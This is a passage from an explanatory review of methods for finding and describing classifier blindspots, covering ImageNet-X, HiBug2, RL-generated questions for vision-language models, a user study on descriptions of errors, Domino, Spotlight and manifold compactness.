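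Some groups, such as images that share a geometric layout, are also hard to describe in words. If the generator can't draw a group of people, the search can't find a blindspot for that group. Metzen and colleagues also had to choose the generator carefully, because newer versions of Stable Diffusion did worse at finding planted errors. Those versions let an object's colour leak into the background.

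### Labelling real photographs

Real photographs avoid these problems, but someone has to record their features. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) had people annotate all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Annotators compared each image with three typical images of its class and marked which of 16 factors made it different, such as pose, background, colour, texture or another object blocking the view.

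They then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

error ratio = (error rate on images with the factor) / (error rate on all images).

A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had an error rate of about 33% on images with unusual textures, objects blocking the view or unusual subcategories, such as a rare breed. That is slightly more than twice its overall error rate of 16%, a gap of 17 points. Part of the gap may come from wrong labels, because ImageNet's labels were also less accurate for the factors on which classifiers did worst. Classes with low accuracy can also inflate the ratio of the two error rates, because it compares images across all classes.

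ImageNet-X couldn't have revealed the minivan blindspot. Its labels record that the colour is different, not that it is orange, so an orange minivan in snow and a green one on a beach get the same two labels, for colour and background. Most of the analysis also uses only the most important factor for each image. This keeps "pose", which annotators marked for about 80% of images, from dominating the results, but it leaves out combinations of factors.

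*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) records the actual values. A version of GPT proposes attributes suited to the task and tags every image, for example "object colour: white" or "object pose: sitting". The program then lists all combinations of tags that at least ten images share. It builds longer combinations from shorter ones, so if fewer than ten images show a white sitting bear, it can skip white sitting bears in snow. A combination counts as a failing group if the classifier's accuracy on it is at least 20 points below its overall accuracy.

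Chen and colleagues applied this to five ImageNet classes of bear, including teddy bears. Using combinations of three tags, they found 1,086 failing groups for the classifier ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for another vision-language model, BLIP. Some of these groups are informative. For instance, BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when man-made objects such as a zoo fence were visible.

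The 1,086 groups must overlap. Each contains at least ten images, so without overlap they would need at least 10,860 images, but the search used only 4,250. To test whether the groups were separate problems, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet18 on 20 more images of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy rose from 50% to 87.5% on that group and from 84.0% to 86.2% on failing groups that shared one of its tags, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on groups with no tag in common. The researchers conclude that the groups are not distinct bugs.

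Some of the groups are probably also due to chance. ResNet18 had an accuracy of about 78% on a separate test set. If that were its true accuracy on every kind of bear, about one in twenty groups of ten images would still score more than 20 points lower. HiBug2 discards a tag combination if its accuracy is higher than that of a shorter version, but even a tiny random drop in accuracy is enough to keep the longer combination. Because groups are compared with overall accuracy, they can also come from a class on which the model is evenly weak.

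Like any search of existing photographs, HiBug2 can measure only combinations that occur in them. To predict failures on other combinations, Chen and colleagues replaced a tag in a failing group with a similar one, or asked GPT to suggest combinations likely to cause confusion. ResNet18's accuracy was lower than its overall accuracy by an average of 7.6% on the groups made by replacing tags and 18.4% on the groups GPT suggested. Neither average drop reached the 20-point threshold.

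Classifiers seem to share broad weaknesses more than narrow ones. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues analysed 2,200 models and found that they had trouble with much the same factors, regardless of their design or training. By contrast, when Chen and colleagues compared the worst 10% of groups for their three bear classifiers, the lists overlapped by only 31%. Metzen and colleagues also found that the failing groups differed considerably between classifiers. A list of narrow blindspots for one classifier may therefore be of little use for another.

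### Questions that vision-language models get wrong

With vision-language models, each image allows many questions, so the number of possible tests is much larger still. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train one model to write valid questions that another answers incorrectly. The first model writes questions about a photograph from COCO, the second answers them, and a third checks whether each question is valid and each answer correct.

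The reward also favours variety. Without that part, the questioner kept generating questions that began with a few phrases such as "How many". The model under test got 66.7% of the valid questions wrong, but the failures were repetitive. With the full reward, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, got 47.6% wrong, compared with 39.9% under the best method that did not use reinforcement learning. The questions also became more complicated during training, such as which traffic light was immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign.

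Gemini 3 Flash judged the final results. Human annotators agreed with its correctness judgments on 75% of the answers they checked, so some of the reported failures may not be real.

A language model grouped the questions by the skills needed to answer them, such as reading signs, counting or detecting damage. The trained questioner tested 126 skills, compared with 109 for the untrained one. Most of the weaknesses that Jain and colleagues call "failure modes or blind spots" would not count as blindspots in the sense used for image classifiers. Questions that require reading a sign are a coherent group, because a person can recognise one before seeing the model's answer. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 57.5% of them wrong, only 10 points more than its average of 47.6%. For questions that require detecting damage, the difference was 3 points.

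Differences were larger for a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which got 29.4% of all valid questions wrong but 49.9% of those that involved reading signs. Even this gap doesn't establish a blindspot, because the questioner had learned to pick questions that the model gets wrong. The error rate on such questions is weak evidence of how the model does on ordinary questions about signs, just as a collection of misclassified zebras is weak evidence of how a model does on zebras in general. Each question also required about three skills on average, so the model may have got a question about a sign wrong because it failed to count or to find the right object.

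To check the weakness with signs, someone would need to write new questions without regard to the model's answers, then compare how the model does on those about signs with how it does on the rest. Madras and colleagues similarly distinguish failure cases, which are individual examples, from failure modes, which are patterns that predict how a model will respond to new inputs. By that standard, Jain and colleagues have found many failure cases and some good candidates for failure modes.

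*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes another automated search for "blind spots" in a small vision-language model. The search started with a list of suspected weaknesses and revised it as results came in. The new categories included refusals to answer and gibberish arithmetic. These describe the model's answers, not the images or questions it was given, so nobody could use them to pick out difficult inputs in advance. They could become blindspots only if someone found out which kinds of image or question cause them.

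## Missed photographs shown to people: when a shared description is wrong

People often describe a blindspot by looking through a classifier's mistakes and noticing what they have in common. Johnson and colleagues tested how often such descriptions are right. They showed participants groups of photographs from a classifier's results and asked them to describe where it failed. When they then measured the classifier's performance on other photographs that fit each description, about half of the descriptions were right.

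### The study

The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise objects in COCO, and its errors were natural because nobody had planted blindspots in it. For each of five classes (airplane, train, giraffe, skis and broccoli), Johnson and colleagues made four groups with Domino, four with PlaneSpot and four by drawing missed photographs at random. Domino and PlaneSpot look for clusters of similar images on which the classifier makes many errors.

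The participants were 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. Before describing any groups from a class, they saw 40 random photographs from that class to learn what its images usually look like. They then saw 20 photographs from each group, with red borders around the ones the classifier had missed. Nobody told them which method had chosen the group. They wrote a description, marked the photographs that fitted it and rated how hard the group was to describe. Each participant described 12 of the 60 groups, and three participants described each group, for a total of 180 descriptions.

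Participants were asked for a single concept that fitted as many of the photographs as possible. In an earlier trial without this rule, people often joined two ideas with an "or", such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal.

### Testing the descriptions

To test a description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank the photographs of the class by how well they matched it. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that actually fitted. For "people feeding a giraffe", a photograph had to show a person, and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. While sorting, they didn't know which method had produced the original group or how often the classifier had failed on it. For comparison, they took the 100 photographs that best matched the class name alone. They counted a description as correct if the classifier's recall was at least 20 points lower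 on the matching photographs than on those 100.

Enough matching photographs (at least 15) were found for 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 70 of those 136 descriptions were correct. The share of correct descriptions was 73% for groups from Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The 35% is not surprising, because images from a blindspot are more common among a classifier's errors than in the class as a whole, so a careful viewer can sometimes notice a blindspot without any search method.

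Johnson and colleagues also tried two other ways of testing the descriptions, which changed the results considerably:

| Test | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Same matching photographs, compared with the whole class | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Different search for matching photographs, compared with the whole class | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

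The choice of comparison matters because CLIP tends to rank typical, unobstructed views highest. The classifier found the broccoli in 88% of the photographs that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all photographs with broccoli. If its recall on "broccoli in a salad" were 50%, the description would be correct by the main test, because 50% is 38 points below 88%, but wrong by the second test, because it is only 8 points below 58%.

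The third test ranks photographs by how much better they fit the description than the plain class name. This finds more photographs that really match the description, but they tend to be harder to classify. In a trial with five descriptions, the classifier's recall on matching photographs was 30% with this search and 47% with the original search. The share of correct descriptions is therefore uncertain, although Domino came first and random errors last in all three tests.

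The study is also small and narrow, with one classifier, one dataset and 15 people, all students. Each person described 12 groups, so the 136 descriptions aren't independent. The study used everyday photographs, which suit people without special training. Doctors looking at X-rays might notice features that the students would miss, or bring their own expectations about what causes errors.

### A good fit is no guarantee

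Participants found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors. On average, their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs in these groups, compared with 9 of the 20 random errors. Several earlier studies had treated such a fit as a sign that a search method worked. They assumed that if most images in a group share a description, the classifier must do badly on images of that kind.

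Johnson and colleagues found no evidence that a description is more likely to be correct when it fits more of a group's photographs. For groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, the correlation between the number of photographs that fitted a description and the size of the performance gap was 0.08. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of these groups. The study had fewer than 90 descriptions, so it can't rule out a correlation of up to about 0.3, but even that would make fit a poor guide to whether a description is correct.

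One reason is that a feature can be common among the errors simply because it is common everywhere. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of zebras, and 14 of 20 randomly chosen misses show people. The miss rate for zebras with people is

P(miss | people) = P(people | miss) × P(miss) / P(people).

The 20 photographs give an estimate only of P(people | miss), the share of missed zebra photographs that show people, which is 70%. The overall miss rate is 20%. If 70% of all zebra photographs show people, the miss rate for zebras with people is 0.7 × 0.2 / 0.7 = 20%, the same as for other zebras. If only 20% of all zebra photographs show people, it is 0.7 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 70%. The description fits the misses equally well in both cases, but it identifies a blindspot only in the second. The 40 random photographs in the study gave participants a rough idea of what was common in each class, though probably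 not of less obvious features.

Search methods can make the problem worse because they select for errors. A method that looks for groups with many errors does better by its own standard when it leaves out similar images that the classifier got right. Plumb and colleagues had warned of this with their example of zebras with people, and Johnson and colleagues think it explains their result.

### When viewers disagree

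The three people who saw the same group often described it differently. Of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three people gave equivalent descriptions for 25%, only two agreed for 45%, and all three differed for 30%. One group on which all three agreed was "broccoli on pizza", found by PlaneSpot.

Deciding which descriptions were equivalent took judgement, and the two annotators disagreed about 22 of the 120 pairs they compared. Johnson and colleagues accepted a pair if either annotator did, so a stricter rule would have counted even fewer pairs as equivalent. But the annotators' instructions treated "children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" as different, so some of the descriptions counted as different may differ only slightly.

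People who describe the same missed photographs differently may all be right. A photograph of broccoli on a pizza may also show melted cheese, a restaurant table and very small pieces of broccoli, and the classifier might do badly on images with any of these. Three people can also agree on a wrong description if they all looked at the same unrepresentative photographs.

The definition of a blindspot requires a concept that people can understand and apply to new images, but they don't all have to think of the same description. Once someone has written "people feeding a giraffe" and settled what counts as feeding, other people can sort photographs by it, even if they would have described the original 20 differently. The coherence of a group of images therefore depends on which description someone chooses for it.

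### Descriptions that are too narrow

People can also describe only part of a blindspot because the search showed them only that part. For example, when the planted group was people wearing glasses, Domino returned images of men wearing glasses.

The test that Johnson and colleagues used would not detect this mistake. Suppose a classifier finds 50% of people wearing glasses, whatever their gender, and 90% of everyone else. The description "men wearing glasses" would pass easily, because the classifier's recall on them is 50%. Some of the 70 correct descriptions in the study may therefore be too narrow. A developer who relied on such a description might collect more photographs of men with glasses and none of women with glasses. To find the mistake, someone would have to test the classifier on women with glasses too and see that it does just as badly on them.

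Plumb and colleagues found that they often had to combine several clusters to reach a suitably general description. For example, on their map of a classifier's representation of neckties, cats wearing ties lay apart from other ties without people. Someone who saw only the cats would have described a small part of the problem. They would have needed to look at both groups to see that the classifier performed poorly on ties without people.

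A description can also be too broad. Accuracy dropped on tench that nobody was holding, but most of the drop came from the ones under water. People make both kinds of mistake when they treat a description as a summary of the images on the screen. Calling a group of images a blindspot is a claim about every image that fits the description, including those the classifier gets right and those nobody has collected yet.

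Testing such a claim requires choosing images that fit the description without looking at the classifier's answers. Several participants asked for a way to do this. One wanted to retrieve other photographs while writing the description, to see how good it was. Johnson and colleagues suggest that search tools should also look for counter-evidence, meaning images that fit the description but the classifier gets right. Most existing tools look for more images like the ones that suggested the description.

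### Domino's own descriptions

If people find it hard to describe failing groups, a program might do it for them. Domino works in three steps. First, it turns the images into representations using a network such as CLIP, which gives similar numbers to a picture and to words that describe it. Second, it divides the images into groups using a mixture model, which treats each group as a cloud of points. For an image with representation z, true label y and predicted label ŷ, the model gives each group j the score

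P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ,

where P(j) is the group's overall share of the images. The first two factors favour groups of similar images, and the last two favour groups with the same kind of error, such as birds that the classifier misses. A larger γ (gamma) gives more weight to the errors and less to similarity.

In the third step, Domino averages the representations in a group and subtracts the average for its most common class, which leaves what is distinctive about the group. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose representation best matches this difference. The subtraction helps remove features that are common in the whole class, such as people in most zebra photographs. But if the group consists of the few zebras with people that the classifier missed, the phrase will still be "people".

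Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known failing group, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the cause of the failure. The name or a synonym was among its top ten phrases in 49% to 57% of settings.

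These figures don't conflict with the 73% in the user study. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how many known groups Domino could find, while Johnson and colleagues measured how many descriptions of its groups were right, without knowing which other groups it had missed.

Comparing a method's groups with known coherent ones can score coherence without asking people, since a group that matches a coherent one must itself be largely coherent. But a method can score well without looking for anything the images have in common. In photographs with a planted spurious correlation, a baseline that sorted images only by their true and predicted labels did better than Domino's mixture model. This baseline does well when most errors of one kind come from the planted group. If nearly everyone wrongly labelled as wearing a necktie also wears glasses, the set of all such errors will match "people with glasses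 and no necktie".

The comparison with earlier methods is also disputed. D'Eon and colleagues, who created Spotlight, say its results in the Domino paper don't match their own experience. They suspect the experiments used a learning rate too low for Spotlight to work properly.

### Spotlight's regions of high loss

Spotlight doesn't divide all the images into groups. It searches the classifier's representation for one region where the average loss is as high as possible. The region has a centre μ (mu) and a precision τ, which is higher for smaller regions (this τ has nothing to do with the performance threshold). An image with representation x_i gets the weight

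k_i = max(1 − τ × ‖x_i − μ‖², 0),

where ‖x_i − μ‖ is its distance from the centre. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. If ℓ_i is the classifier's loss on the image, the method chooses μ and τ to maximise

(sum of k_i × ℓ_i) / (sum of k_i), provided that the sum of k_i is at least S.

Without the minimum size S, the best region would contain just the image with the highest loss. After finding one region, Spotlight reduces the losses of the images inside it and searches again.

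d'Eon and colleagues trained a network to classify the gender of faces in FairFace, a collection of about 100,000 photographs. The regions that Spotlight found included faces seen from the side, young children, and faces in shadow or partly hidden. In ImageNet, one region contained animals half hidden among leaves, from many different classes. By contrast, the individual images with the highest losses had little in common. One showed a squirrel holding a slice of pizza, with the label "pizza".

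They had to look at the images in a region to judge what those images had in common, and they state that it isn't possible to quantify whether a region is meaningful. They therefore couldn't choose the minimum region size automatically. In FairFace, a region covering 0.1% of the images was hard to describe, while one covering 10% had a much lower average loss. They set the minimum at 2% for images.

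Their own judgement also had limits. In a set of 6,000 chest X-rays, they recognised two groups on which the classifier failed: those with the letter "R" at the side and those with very high contrast. None of them was an expert in radiology, so they could not tell whether the images in other regions had anything medically important in common.

### Manifold compactness

Yu and colleagues argue that coherence can be measured without people or group labels. Their score, manifold compactness, is based on which images are near each other in a representation such as CLIP's. The name comes from the idea that images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of possible representations. The straight-line distance between two points on a curved surface can be misleading, just as the length of a tunnel through the Earth would understate the journey between two cities. Links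 between near neighbours follow the surface more closely.

To calculate the score, they link each image to its ten nearest neighbours. Let q_ij be 1 if image j is one of the neighbours of image i, and 0 otherwise. The compactness of a group S is

MC(S) = (1 / |S|) × (sum of q_ij over all i and j in S).

The score is the number of an image's ten nearest neighbours that belong to the same group, averaged over the group's images. A random 5% of the images would score about 0.5, and the whole collection would score 10 because every neighbour is inside it. The score is therefore useful only for comparing groups of the same size.

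Yu and colleagues offer two main pieces of evidence that the score reflects coherence. First, they calculated it for equal-sized random samples of different groups of CelebA photographs. The score was 0.07 for everyone, 0.13 for women, 0.35 for blond people and 0.38 for blond women. These values are low because most of an image's neighbours fall outside a small sample. Each time they made a description more specific, the score rose. Variance, a simpler measure of how spread out the images are, didn't always fall as they expected. It was higher for blond men than for blond people in general.

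A random subset of a group would be about as compact as the whole group, so the increase does show that people of the same gender and hair colour lie near each other in the representation. But the comparison starts from groups that already have names. For the score to replace human judgement, people would also have to be able to name most compact groups. The comparison also assumes that a narrower description is always more coherent, although "blond women" is hardly easier to recognise than "women".

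The second piece of evidence comes from Eyuboglu and colleagues' collection of networks with known failing groups. Yu and colleagues ranked four search methods by compactness and by how well their groups matched the known ones. The two rankings agreed for groups planted by rarity or mislabelling. For groups planted by correlation, they differed only in the order of Domino and Spotlight. This agreement is encouraging, but it is based on only four methods.

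One of the four was their own method, MCSD, which searches for high loss and compactness together. It gives every image a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and maximises

(sum of w_i × ℓ_i) + λ × (sum of w_i × w_j × q_ij),

where λ sets the importance of compactness and the weights can add up to no more than a chosen share of the images. MCSD naturally came first on compactness, since it searches for it. It also matched the known groups best. Between 47% and 61% of its ten highest-ranked images came from the known group, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino.

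### Does a blindspot need a name?

A search for compact regions may return a group that nobody can describe, as happened with the X-rays grouped by their frequencies. The best argument for counting such a group as a blindspot is that a computer can do most of what the definition asks of a person. Once MCSD has found a region, Yu and colleagues train a small network to recognise it from the representation alone. They can then pick out new images from the region without knowing whether the classifier gets them right, and so test the classifier on them even if nobody has described what they share. For blond people in CelebA, the classifier's accuracy was 33.8% on the new images from the region, compared with 76.4% on the whole class.

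Compactness also gives some protection against the mistake about zebras with people. Suppose 1,000 such photographs lie close together and the classifier misses 100 of them, scattered at random among the rest. A group of only the 100 misses would have a compactness of about 1, because nine in ten of each image's neighbours would be photographs the classifier got right. To score well, a group has to include those neighbours, and its error rate then falls to about 10%. Participants in the user study had no such protection, because a description can fit all 20 misses however many similar photographs the classifier gets right.

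Supporters can also argue that names are unreliable. Three people agreed on a description for only a quarter of the groups, and d'Eon and colleagues could not tell whether a radiologist would see a meaning in some groups of X-rays. If a group's status depends on who looks at it, a score that always gives the same result is appealing.

The best argument against counting unnamed regions is that closeness in a representation depends on the network that produced it and may have little to do with how people sort images. Plumb and colleagues looked for a known blindspot, frisbees without dogs or people, on a map of a classifier's representation. The images were scattered like outliers instead of forming a cluster. Anyone can understand this description, but a search for compact groups on that map would probably miss the blindspot. Two images may also be close together because of a shared camera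 setting or a quirk of the network. Yu and colleagues got similar results on CelebA with three different representations, but they didn't test whether people could name the groups.

A compact group can also be too narrow. Someone has to choose the size of the region, and in CelebA, accuracy ranged from 19% when the region covered 1% of blond people to 68% when it covered 30%. Any of these regions could be a compact part of a larger failing group, and the score doesn't show where that group ends.

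A developer can also use a name to decide which images to collect. Yu and colleagues did this for part of their repair of the CelebA network. The group that MCSD found among blond people consisted of men, so they used CelebA's labels to add photographs of blond men to the training data. The group it found among people without blond hair consisted of women in a vintage style. CelebA has no label for that style, so they added the images that MCSD had found.

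The classifier's lowest accuracy on any labelled group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, compared with 42.4% when the researchers added the same number of random photographs instead. But that score covers only labelled groups, and the researchers added the vintage photographs together with another set, so it doesn't show whether the vintage photographs helped.

Most researchers define a blindspot as a group of images with a confirmed performance gap and a description that people can apply. Until someone finds that description, the group is only a candidate. The classifier was right on 75.7% of the images in the vintage region, compared with 98.2% of all images of people without blond hair. But "women in a vintage style" also fits photographs outside the region, and the classifier may do much better on those, so the description needs to be tested separately.
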